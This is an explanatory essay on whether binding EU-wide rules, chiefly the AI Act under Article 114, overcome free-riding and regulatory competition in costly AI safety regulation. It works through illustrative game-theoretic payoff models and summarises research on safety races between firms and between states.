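# Whether uniform supranational rules overcome free-riding in costly AI safety regulation

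## Why a state might not regulate alone, and what the EU can do about it

When a government regulates artificial intelligence (AI) for safety, it pays for inspectors, and the companies it regulates run the tests. Other governments can avoid these costs while their people share in any safety that results. Companies that dislike the rules may also invest elsewhere. One proposed remedy is for supranational institutions to set a single binding rule for all the states. The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 states with a common legislature and court, is the main test of this idea for AI because in 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which applies across the bloc.

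The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, is an example of a government acting alone. The Labour Party took office in July 2024 with plans for a narrow bill on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Tech Monitor reported that the bill would have required companies to submit their models to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. Ministers then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that they had chosen to wait and align with Donald Trump's administration because they were concerned that regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Earlier that year, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* had attributed the delay to fear of a backlash from Washington and quoted a senior Labour source who admitted that there were still "no hard proposals" for the text.

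By late 2026 Britain still had no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the House of Commons, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so it could lose access to them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. His wider plans still contained "no obligation on AI developers", as Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's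 AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*.

The accounts of the original delay rely partly on unnamed sources, and they differ on whether ministers worried more about business or diplomacy. None describes a minister who thought Britain could leave the testing to others. That would have been free-riding, a separate motive that discussions of AI regulation often confuse with these worries.

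### Free-riding and regulatory competition

Free-riding is benefiting from something others pay for without contributing. Suppose the British institute tested a model before release, found that it would help a user attack a hospital network, and required the developer to fix it. The developer would probably sell the same fixed model in Canada and Japan, making patients there safer even though neither country had spent anything on the test. The Canadian government would then have less reason to fund its own testing. If every government reasons this way, less testing happens than they would all like, even if no company relocates.

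Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms. It can arise even if every safety benefit stays inside the country that regulates, as long as firms can choose between jurisdictions. The classic case, from American company law, began without a cross-border hazard. In 1890 New Jersey passed a permissive law with low registration fees, and Delaware tried to copy it to attract companies.

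Some scholars welcome regulatory competition because firms may pick out the more efficient rules and a state can try a new policy without committing its neighbours. With AI safety, the fear is that several governments might each prefer to require testing if their rivals did too, but end up requiring none. The press reports suggest that roughly this happened in Britain. Ministers hesitated to be stricter than the United States, though so far as the reports show, they had prepared no argument against testing itself.

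The two problems can also make each other worse. A state that loosens its clean-air law may gain a factory and its jobs while the wind carries some of the smoke over the border. Similarly, a country without AI testing might get both the safer model that its neighbour paid for and the new office that the developer decided not to open in the neighbouring country.

Free-riding and the fear of losing companies call for different remedies. If free-riding were the only problem, governments could pool money for a joint testing institute and leave their national laws alone. Pooled money would do little for a government that fears losing companies, because companies would still bear compliance costs in some countries and not in others. Equal rules remove that fear, but they do not guarantee safety, since rules are also equal when no country has any.

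### One rule for every member

The proposed remedy is to apply the same safety rule to all the states from the same date. No member can then win a company from another by requiring less testing, or benefit from the others' regulation while sparing its own developers the burden. Game theorists describe this as changing each state's payoffs. A rule is supranational if institutions above the states make and enforce it and their decisions bind even the members that voted against them. Harmonisation is a broader term for replacing differing national rules with a shared minimum or a single standard.

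Supporters often describe the goal as a level playing field, where competitors face the same rules and none gains from laxer ones. Martucci (2023), in *Level playing field*, traces the idea through half a century of EU law, from trade agreements of 1972 and a banking directive of 1977 to about thirty legislative acts between 2020 and 2022. He finds that the term refers both to fairness among firms within the EU's market and to fairness between European firms and foreign ones, which may face lighter rules at home. A politician who promises a level playing field can mean either, and a law can make competition fairer within the EU without changing the terms on which European firms compete with foreign ones.

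Martucci also records why companies cannot settle the matter among themselves. The European Commission, the EU's executive, rejected in its guidelines on competition law the defence that a restrictive agreement between firms is justified because it makes competition fair. It said that securing fair conditions is "a task for the legislator".

A common rule can work as its supporters claim only if the members are one another's relevant competitors and the rule binds all of them. British ministers were watching Washington, so a rule shared with Belgium and Portugal would hardly have reassured them. A member that could stay out or comply late would be worse for the others than a lax country overseas, because its firms would be undercutting theirs from inside the same market. The first condition depends on the AI industry, and the second is largely a matter of EU law.

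### How the EU binds a reluctant member

An ordinary treaty binds only the states that agree to it, so the government with the most to gain from the others' restraint can decline to join. Governments sometimes reject even declarations without legal force. At the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, as Crum recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), all the EU member states and China supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A state that joins the EU, by contrast, consents in advance even to laws it later votes against, and can then avoid them only by leaving the Union.

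Most EU laws need the approval of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, which is made up of national ministers. The Council usually decides by qualified majority. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* lists two conditions for passing a law proposed by the Commission: at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80% of EU legislation passes this way. A law can therefore bind as many as twelve states whose governments opposed it.

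Any thirteen states can block a law, because only fourteen would be left in favour. A smaller group can block it only if it includes at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population between them. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) explain the four-state minimum as a way to limit the larger states' power to block proposals together. They put the population share at "at least 35%", but opponents with exactly 35% would leave the supporters with the 65% they need. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the population, but because of the four-state minimum, a law still passes if only those three vote against it. An abstention counts as a vote against, and a law that passes still binds the states that abstained.

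Whether the EU can pass a law by majority vote depends on the law's legal basis, the treaty article under which the EU acts. For AI, the important one is Article 114 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). It allows the Parliament and the Council to bring national laws closer together when the aim is "the establishment and functioning of the internal market", the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Under its third paragraph, the Commission must start from a high level of protection when it proposes market rules on health, safety, the environment or consumers. Article 115, in EUR-Lex's consolidated version of 2008, also covers laws that affect the internal market, but it requires the Council to be unanimous and allows only directives. Because Article 114 does not require unanimity, no single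 government can veto a safety law based on it.

A common safety rule adopted under the same article would leave other forms of competition between member states at least partly open. The article does not cover taxes or the rights of employees, so a state that can no longer attract AI companies with lax safety rules could still attract them with a low corporate tax. Subsidies are controlled separately, and Martucci links those controls to the Commission's warning during the Covid-19 pandemic about subsidy races that states with "deeper pockets" would win.

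The form of an EU law affects how quickly and evenly it binds member states. A directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation. *European Union directives*, a summary on the EU's law portal EUR-Lex, gives the usual deadline as about two years. If a state misses it, the Commission can take that state to the EU's Court of Justice, and fines may follow, but in the meantime firms in different countries work under different laws. The EU aims to keep the share of directives that members have failed to write into national law at 1%. A regulation applies directly in the member states without national legislation, but EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* notes that certain states have opt-outs from some regulations.

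Lawmakers must also choose between a minimum standard and a fixed one. Under minimum harmonisation, member states may go above the EU standard but not below it. Under maximum harmonisation, they may do neither. A minimum standard is enough to stop undercutting, and it lets a more cautious country adopt stricter rules. A fixed standard spares firms from meeting 27 sets of national additions, but it ties the cautious country to whatever the majority would accept.

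Article 114 lets that country depart from the common rule in limited cases. It may keep an existing national rule for reasons such as public health or security, or to protect the environment or the working environment. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to itself that arose after the common rule was adopted. The Commission then has six months, which it can sometimes extend by another six, to approve or reject the national rule. If it does not decide in time, the rule is approved. The permitted grounds all concern protection, so they are of little use to a state that wants to attract business with weaker rules. A government that wanted stricter testing of advanced AI would also struggle to use them, because the danger would rarely be specific to its own country.

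### The AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation that the Commission proposed in 2021. The Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the two signed it on 13 June, according to European Sources Online. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, when governments elsewhere were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, is to improve the functioning of the internal market and promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Some of its duties apply to the developers of the most capable models. Its main legal basis is Article 114; a second article, on personal data, supports certain limits on police use of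 biometric identification and similar tools. The EU relied on Article 114 again when it amended the Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The first recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the numbered explanations that precede its articles, are about states that regulate too much or too differently, not the free-riding problem of states that regulate too little. The legislators observed that some member states had already explored national AI rules, and feared that diverging rules would fragment the market and leave firms unsure of the law. They also wrote that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to, although national law on other matters, such as employment or the protection of minors, can still limit particular uses.

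The mismatch fits Martucci's finding that, across EU law, institutions invoke the level playing field mostly as an extra justification for measures that have another legal foundation. A uniform duty still stops one member state from undercutting another, whatever the legislators' purpose, but that purpose affects how strict the duty will be. A legislature that wants to prevent fragmentation needs the member states to agree on one standard, and a lenient standard would achieve that as well as a demanding one.

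## How a common rule changes each state's choice

A uniform duty changes the choice each member state faces, whatever the EU's legislators wanted from the AI Act. A small model can show when that change leaves the members better off. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real law's costs or benefits. The model treats regulation as a yes-or-no decision and at first assumes that all states are identical.

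### The choice with and without the rule

Suppose a bloc has *n* member states. Each state that regulates gives every member, itself included, a safety benefit *b*. It pays a cost *c*, which includes both government spending and the work its companies must do. A state that regulates alone also loses business worth *d* to the other members. If some of the others regulate too, it loses only *d* multiplied by the share of the other members that do not regulate. A state that does not regulate gains business worth *d* multiplied by the share of the others that do. If no state regulates, each gets zero.

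Take a bloc of 27 with *b* = 1, *c* = 10 and *d* = 4. One state's result then depends on its own choice and on what the other 26 do:

| | No other state regulates | 13 of the others regulate | All 26 others regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state regulates | −13 | 2 | 17 |
| The state stays out | 0 | 15 | 30 |

Each state is 13 better off staying out, whatever the others do. Without a common rule, every state therefore stays out and gets zero, although each would get 17 if they all regulated.

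The same holds for any numbers. Let *m* be the number of other members that regulate. A state that regulates gets

(*m* + 1)*b* − *c* − *d*(*n* − 1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

and a state that stays out gets

*mb* + *dm*/(*n* − 1).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *b* − *c* − *d*. The number *m* drops out because regulating has the same effect on a state's business however many others regulate. The state loses business to the others when few of them regulate, and gives up business it could have won from them when many do. A state will therefore regulate voluntarily only if *b* exceeds *c* + *d*.

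Under a common rule, no business moves between members and each state gets *nb* − *c*, so all of them gain if *nb* exceeds *c*. The rule therefore improves the outcome when *b* lies between *c*/*n* and *c* + *d*, or between about 0.37 and 14 in the example. The states would regulate anyway if *b* were above that range, and the rule would leave each of them worse off if *b* were below it.

The model also separates free-riding from regulatory competition. If *d* is zero, so that no business moves, a lone regulator in the example still gets −9, because regulating costs it 10 and it keeps only one of the 27 units of safety it creates. If business does move, but the whole safety benefit, worth 12, stays in the state that regulates, a lone regulator gets −2. Each state gets 2 if all of them regulate, so a common rule can help even if no benefit crosses a border.

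People disagree about how much business is at stake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies seek out the laxest jurisdiction, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the assumption that rivals are lax, noting that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and requires security assessments before companies deploy a model. That dispute concerns world powers more than members of one bloc. Even if the sceptics are right and *d* is small, a state whose regulation mostly protects other states' citizens would still hesitate to act alone.

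### Why a promise would not hold

If the 27 governments only promised one another to regulate, each would gain by breaking its promise. In the example, a government that stays out while the other 26 regulate gets 30 instead of 17. Each of the others loses little, since it still gets about 15.8. But if every government breaks its promise, they all get zero.

A smaller group of volunteers has the same problem. If thirteen states regulated and fourteen stayed out, each of the thirteen would get about 0.8, slightly better than nothing, but any one of them could still gain 13 by leaving.

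A government will follow the rule only if breaking it costs more than it saves. In the model, the penalty must exceed *c* + *d* − *b*, which is again 13. A government that expected a fine of 5 would do better to break the rule and pay.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the conditions under which cooperation can survive without such a penalty. The paper is about companies, but its five factors also apply to states: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a small gain for anyone who exploits the others, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. In the example, the shared gain is a substantial 17, but the lone cooperator's loss and the exploiter's extra gain are both 13. An enforceable rule removes these two reasons to defect, so the members need less trust in one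 another, though they still have to trust the enforcer.

The case for legal force is weaker if governments fear losing companies but do not hope to attract any. In the earlier version where the safety benefit is 12 and goes only to the state that regulates, such a government gets 2 by regulating when all the others do, and zero by staying out. It would therefore keep its promise as long as it believed the others would keep theirs. The British ministers who waited for Washington may have been in roughly this position. If so, a credible American assurance would have helped them more than a court.

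Most published versions of the argument assume the harder case. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes actors who agree that a safety measure would benefit them all but still free-ride on one another's efforts or cannot make their promises credible. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds that two of the usual remedies fail because they cannot be enforced. Companies can escape national regulation by moving to laxer countries, and no global authority can make states comply with treaties. The EU can answer the second objection among its own members, because the Commission can take a member state to court, but the Commission has no such power over the United States or China.

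When no court can enforce an agreement between rivals, they have to enforce it themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two leading powers that could pause development of the most advanced AI. A country that pauses alone is exposed to the other's progress. If both pause, both gain from a lower risk of catastrophe, but each is still tempted to advance in secret. Gan finds that they can sustain the pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, the two may race, because neither will pause if it expects the other to continue.

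In Gan's example, the trailing country is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would catch up sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. More monitoring could make up for the lost time until month 18.9, after which it would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Gan takes his main inputs from a published scenario and calls the calibration illustrative, so the specific dates should not be relied on, but the example shows how an agreement both sides want can become too expensive to monitor.

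EU members have an easier task because an EU regulation is public law in all of them at once, so none can secretly lack the rule. A member could still inspect its companies less carefully than the others do, which would be much harder for them to detect. The standard theory of harmonisation sets this possibility aside. In *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy* (2004), Holzinger and Knill define regulatory cooperation strictly as legal obligation and assume that every country complies fully, because otherwise they could derive no predictions. The model here also assumes full compliance.

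Exclusion from a market could serve as a penalty where no court has power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma", in which rivals give up checking AI systems to keep their relative position. It proposes that democracies form a coalition and open their markets only to those who meet verifiable safety standards. In the model's terms, an outside country would join if it stood to lose more than 13 from exclusion. A coalition with small markets, or one that needed the outsider's products, could not threaten a loss that large.

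A binding agreement also has to cover whatever the parties are competing over. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about companies, examines the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American firms signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model it does not slow them down, because each firm still gains as much as before from getting ahead. If only one firm holds back, its rivals slow down only partly. States can likewise agree on a testing duty and go on competing over anything it leaves out.

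### Costs that a uniform rule leaves in place

If the cost of regulating in the example rises from 10 to 30, a state that regulates alone gets −33. Under a common rule each state gets 27 − 30 = −3, which is far better than regulating alone but worse than having no regulation. The common rule removes the disadvantage relative to states that don't regulate, since no member can undercut another, but each state still bears a cost greater than its benefit.

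The benefit also depends on how the rule is designed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the creators of a general-purpose AI system and the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak rules that bind only the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both groups act as a commitment between them and leave all of them better off than no regulation would. Even a rule adopted by all twenty-seven governments could therefore backfire if it were weak and bound only the specialists.

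Rules also vary in strictness, which a yes-or-no model leaves out. Holzinger and Knill expect negotiators to agree on a level between those favoured by the strictest and laxest members, depending on the voting rule, the members' interests and their relative power. If the bloc fixes a single standard, strict states loosen their rules and lax states tighten theirs, so the average strictness hardly changes. If it sets only a minimum, the average rises at first as lax states tighten their rules, but competition then leads strict states to loosen theirs towards the minimum.

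Under a common minimum standard, a cautious country can require further tests, but it often has no reason to. It has to weigh the extra benefit to itself against the extra cost and the business it might lose, just as a regulator acting alone does.

The timing of a common rule also affects how strict it is. Holzinger and Knill predict that if states have already been weakening their rules on production to attract industry, negotiators will start from that lower level and settle on a laxer common standard. The EU may have avoided this problem with AI because it legislated when some members had only begun to explore their own rules, so competition had had little time to weaken them.

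So far every state has paid the same cost. Suppose instead that two states host most of the bloc's AI developers and face a cost of 40 each, while the other 25 face a cost of 8. Under a common rule each host gets 27 − 40 = −13 and each of the others gets 27 − 8 = 19. The bloc as a whole gains 449, but the hosts would rather have no rule.

The outcome depends on how the bloc votes. If it requires unanimity, either host can veto the rule until the others compensate it. The other 25 states can easily afford this, since a payment of just over 1 from each would cover the hosts' combined loss of 26. If the bloc decides by qualified majority, the 25 can outvote the hosts and pay them nothing. Since two states cannot block an EU law on their own, the hosts would have to find allies or persuade the majority to soften the text.

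The example probably understates the hosts' importance. It assumes that each state's regulation contributes equally to safety, but rules about how companies develop AI achieve little in a country with no developers. If all of the benefit came from regulating the two hosts, an agreement among the other 25 states would not make them any safer, so they would have more reason to offer compensation or insist on a vote.

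Companies outside the bloc may also win business. If each member loses *e* to countries that do not share the rule, the members gain only when *nb* exceeds *c* + *e*. With the original numbers, each member gets 17 − *e*, so the rule is still worthwhile as long as *e* is below 17. The size of *e* depends on whether developers would leave or hold back their products.

Advocates of European rules sometimes do not mention this loss. For example, *Regulate or stagnate*, published by the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the problem in the global AI market is a lack of common regulation, and that shared rules would give companies a level playing field. An EU law can provide such rules only for sales in Europe.

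A larger club of countries would lose less business to outsiders, but its members would have less in common. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe the choice as a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. They expect pressure for harmonisation within clubs of countries with similar interests. Where interests differ and the stakes are high, they expect countries to turn inwards.

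### When states want different rules

The main argument for letting members set their own rules is that some governments fear AI more than others, so a single rule will be too strict for some or too lax for others. *AI regulation a comparison of centralized and decentralized approaches in federal systems* finds a distinct gap in attitudes to risk between the EU and the United States.

The economist Raghuram Rajan thinks the world may gain from this gap. In *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* (Chicago Booth, 2025), he argues that European regulators step in while an industry is small and its older competitors dominate the debate, so they regulate too much. American regulators, he argues, wait until the industry is rich enough to shape the rules, so they regulate too little.

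If the two systems remain different, American companies can experiment at home and meet Europe's stricter standards when they expand abroad. They will look for cheap ways to comply, and some of these may improve products in the United States too. Rajan most fears that one side will force its rules on the other.

He concedes, however, that "American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up". His mechanism works if the dangerous version of a product stays in the lax country until someone has fixed it. It also relies on companies finding the strict market worth the effort of complying. The EU as a whole probably is, but a company might skip a small member state that had its own testing regime, so the argument is weaker for differences between member states.

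Cross-border harm changes the calculation, as the model can show. Suppose that 17 of the 27 states value each regulating state's contribution at 1, as before, but the other ten value it at only 0.2. The cost is again 10 for every state. Under a common rule, each of the ten receives a benefit of 5.4, so it has a net loss of 4.6 and a legitimate grievance.

If one of the ten reluctant states opts out, it saves 10, but the bloc as a whole loses a net 9, because that state's regulation was worth 17 to the states that care most and 2 to the ten reluctant states combined. If regulation benefited only the state that adopted it, the state opting out would still save 10 but would give up only 0.2. The other members might still lose some business to it, but they would be no less safe.

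The case for letting states set different rules is therefore strong only when harms stay within one state. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that researchers favour international agreements partly because no jurisdiction can contain AI-related harms within its borders. They add that competition could lead states to neglect safety, and that checking compliance needs cooperation because the AI hardware supply chain is global.

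Not all harms from AI cross borders. When a city uses a faulty system to rank housing applications, the victims are mostly its own residents, so other countries have little to gain from dictating the rule. A model that helps criminals break into computers, however, can do damage in any country.

Some lawyers think states already have duties to people abroad. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life obliges states to guard against a possible existential threat from AI, even without scientific certainty about the danger. They cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held states responsible for significant damage that activities on their territory cause to people elsewhere. On this view, a government cannot defend lax rules merely by saying that its own voters accept the risk.

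The opinion concerned environmental damage, and Druzin and two other lawyers extended it to AI themselves. Much of their argument rests on the precautionary principle, and lawyers dispute how far that principle applies outside environmental law. Even if a court agreed with them, it would establish a duty to regulate but would not require states to adopt identical rules, since Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the rules should take.

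A bloc could accept the argument from cross-border harm and still leave its members some freedom. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this middle position, arguing that coordination does not require the same regulation everywhere but does require attention to the gaps that arise when companies develop AI in one country and people use it in another. That would favour common rules for powerful models sold across the bloc and national choice over uses whose effects stay within one country. The AI Act does not follow this division. For instance, it bans social scoring in every member state, although a national scoring scheme would mainly hurt the people who live under it.

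## When firms rather than states bear the cost

In the previous section's model, each state that regulated paid a single cost of 10, which combined government and company spending. In practice, ministers vote for a safety rule and companies do most of the work of complying with it. Suppose the government pays 2 of the 10 and companies pay 8. When all 27 states regulate, the people of each state receive a safety benefit worth 27 and pay 2 in taxes, while their companies lose 8. The state as a whole still gains 17, but its companies would rather have no rule.

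Companies that dislike regulation would still prefer a common rule to a national one. Either rule would cost them 8, but if their government regulated alone, they could also lose business worth 4 to companies in other member states. They may therefore start asking for a common rule once they expect their own government to act anyway.

Unlike governments, companies can respond to a costly rule by raising their prices or moving abroad. They can also lobby for laxer rules by threatening to leave, as Holzinger and Sommerer point out in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*. The threat may work even if the company would never carry it out, because ministers rarely know how profitable the company would be under the rule. A company can't escape a common rule by moving to another member state, but it can still threaten to leave the bloc or stop selling there.

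### A cartel that the law enforces

Holzinger and Sommerer argue that common standards can benefit the firms that pay for them, because they work like a cartel. When companies privately agree to keep prices high, each can gain by undercutting the others. A private agreement to run expensive safety tests would have the same weakness and might also break EU competition law. If the law sets the standard instead, authorities can enforce it, and neither firms nor governments can deviate from it.

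One of Holzinger and Sommerer's examples comes from the car industry of the 1980s. A large German carmaker proposed to the environment minister that catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, become the norm, on condition that a European directive bound its competitors too. The researchers infer that the company hoped to profit from a lead in the technology and feared fierce competition if Germany alone set the standard. They call the case anecdotal, and their data on environmental rules in 24 countries cannot show how often such fears led to European legislation.

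A legal cartel works only if the rule binds every firm that competes for the same customers. A product standard governs what firms may sell in a market, wherever they made it, so a Japanese car sold in Europe needs the same catalytic converter as a German one. A process standard governs how firms make something and applies only where they make it. If the EU limits the smoke from steelworks, a foreign steelmaker can ignore the limit and still sell its steel in Europe. Firms have another reason to want common product standards, which is to avoid having the same product approved several times under different national rules.

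Firms may also gain from their rivals' caution. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, including careful developers. Trout also expects developers to spend too little on safety research, partly because much of the benefit goes to others. A rule that made every developer contribute would reduce this free-riding between firms, even if all the developers were in one country.

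### Passing the cost on to customers

A firm can raise its prices more easily when its rivals face the same new cost. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a standard economic model in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price then adjusts until customers buy it all. Suppose there are two firms with almost identical products, and a rule adds €3 to the cost of each unit. Tsoy's equations imply the following changes:

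| | Price | Profit per unit, first firm | Profit per unit, second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first firm must comply | +€1 | −€2 | +€1 |
| Both firms must comply | +€2 | −€1 | −€1 |

If the rule binds only one of two competing firms, customers pay a third of that firm's extra cost and its rival makes more money. If the rule binds both, customers pay two-thirds. With five such firms, customers pay a sixth when one firm must comply and five-sixths when all must. This difference gives firms a reason to prefer a common rule to a national one, but they still lose something under the common rule, so it doesn't give them a reason to want a rule at all.

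The calculation applies to costs that grow with sales, like the cost of fitting a converter to every car. But a developer pays for an AI model's pre-release testing once, however many people use the model. In Tsoy's model, a fixed payment reduces a firm's profit without changing how much it sells, so the price stays the same. Customers would pay more only if the cost drove some firms out and left the others with less competition. The argument that firms can pass on a shared cost is therefore weaker for pre-release testing than for car exhausts. It is stronger for duties that take more work as use grows, such as monitoring users' requests for signs of misuse.

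### The dilemma zone

Enforcing a cartel helps its members only if they do better when all of them keep to it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when this is true of firms racing to develop a powerful AI system. In the basic model, two firms work through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. A safe firm pays a small cost at every step. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

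Suppose unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but face a 60% chance of disaster, and the race is short enough that the prize matters far more than the cost of safety or anything earned along the way. Let winning the whole prize at the safe speed be worth 1 per step. Two safe firms share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe firm beats a safe one and wins sooner, which makes the prize worth 1.5 per step, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so it gets 0.6 on average. Two unsafe firms share the prize and get 0.3 each on average.

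| | The other firm is safe | The other firm is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The firm is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| The firm is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each firm does better by skipping safety, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0.3, although they could have had 0.5.

When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, firms do better if all of them are safe. Han and colleagues assume that firms tend to copy their most successful competitors, and find that safe behaviour then spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between these two values is the "dilemma zone", where firms skip safety although they would all gain if everyone kept to it. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone runs from about 0.33 to 0.78. Above it, the danger is great enough to make firms careful without a rule. A rule would leave firms worse off below the zone, because the extra speed is worth the risk to them.

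The zone starts at a one-in-three chance of disaster, which is very high, but the starting point depends on how much time safety takes. If unsafe firms are only 5% faster, the zone starts at just under a one-in-twenty chance.

In the upper part of the zone, firms may not need a law. At a 70% risk, an unsafe firm facing a safe one gets 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe too. A firm that trusted its rival to be safe would therefore be safe as well. Without that trust, it would probably skip safety, because by being safe it gains only 0.05 if the rival is also safe and loses 0.225 if the rival is not. A credible promise could be enough, as an American assurance might have been for the British ministers.

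The model measures welfare by what the racing firms receive. In its main version, a disaster harms only the firm that caused it, and the results stay the same when the firms share the damage. If the public also suffered, a safety rule could be worthwhile at risks well below the dilemma zone. The model also doesn't allow a firm that dislikes the rule to leave the race or continue it in another country.

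Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, add private regulators to the race. The government licenses and pays these regulators. In the paper's main example, a regulator that invests in good inspection catches an unsafe firm 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe firm, while a regulator that does not invest catches nobody. Firms can see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be safe.

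The outcome depends on how the government pays the regulators. Paying them only when they catch an unsafe firm fails, because firms behave well under a good regulator, which then catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in inspection. As inspection gets worse, the firms skip safety again. Bova and colleagues get better results when the government pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe firm. Many regulators then keep investing, and firms become safer in the dilemma zone, where they would jointly gain from safety but each is tempted to skip it. But if inspectors catch too many unsafe firms, firms also become cautious in cases where they would jointly gain from taking the risk.

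Firms in this model must accept a regulator before they can deploy an advanced system, so again they cannot escape the rule. But they adjust to how well the regulator enforces it, and they will exploit a regulator that has stopped monitoring them. Passing the same law everywhere is therefore not enough to make the cartel comparison hold.

### How strict a rule can firms accept?

The race models treat safety as a yes-or-no choice between rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* instead lets the strictness of the rule vary. Its two firms are the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. Both can improve the product's safety, which customers value, and they share the revenue. Because the cost of safety work rises with the square of the effort, dividing the work costs less than leaving it all to one firm.

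In an example adapted from the paper, the firms have equal costs and each receives half the revenue. Without regulation, the developer brings safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Now suppose the law sets a minimum of 0.49, below the product's existing safety level, that binds only the specialist. The developer can then stop its own safety work, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist can just afford to do so, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

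If the law sets a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, both firms do better:

| | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimums of 0.5 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The firms could not have achieved this result by promising each other to do more, because the specialist acts last and would earn more by doing less than it had promised once the developer had done its part. A law can hold the specialist to its promise, and the paper suggests this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

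Stricter rules eventually remove the gain. With minimums of 1 and 2, neither firm in the example would make any profit, and with higher minimums they would not make the product. The only form of exit in the model is for either firm to refuse to take part, which leaves both with zero. Neither can take the product to a market with laxer rules.

Tsoy's model adds competition between the firms that use the AI. One provider sells access to a language model to several of these firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can pay for additional safety training before they compete for customers. They also bear the cost of accidents, such as when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

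The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little. Its work makes the model safer for every agency, but it negotiates the fees after it has spent the money, so it recovers only part of what the work is worth to them.

A moderate minimum standard for the provider can therefore increase the industry's total profit. But it does not make the product safer as long as the agencies are also spending money on safety, because they cut their own work as the provider does more. Safety improves only once the standard is so high that the agencies do no safety work. Profit may still rise at that point if competition between the agencies is not too intense or the provider has little bargaining power. As the standard rises further, profits fall,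 and the provider leaves the market once it can no longer make a profit. If a strict standard applies to the agencies instead, they may stop using the AI.

The backfiring effect doesn't appear in Tsoy's model, where a weak minimum for the agencies changes nothing and a stricter one never makes the provider do less. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other model's simplified costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining between firms. Neither paper tests its prediction on real companies, so it is unclear whether a weak rule for the firms that adapt AI would do harm or have no effect. Both models support placing some of the duty on the developer of the underlying AI model.

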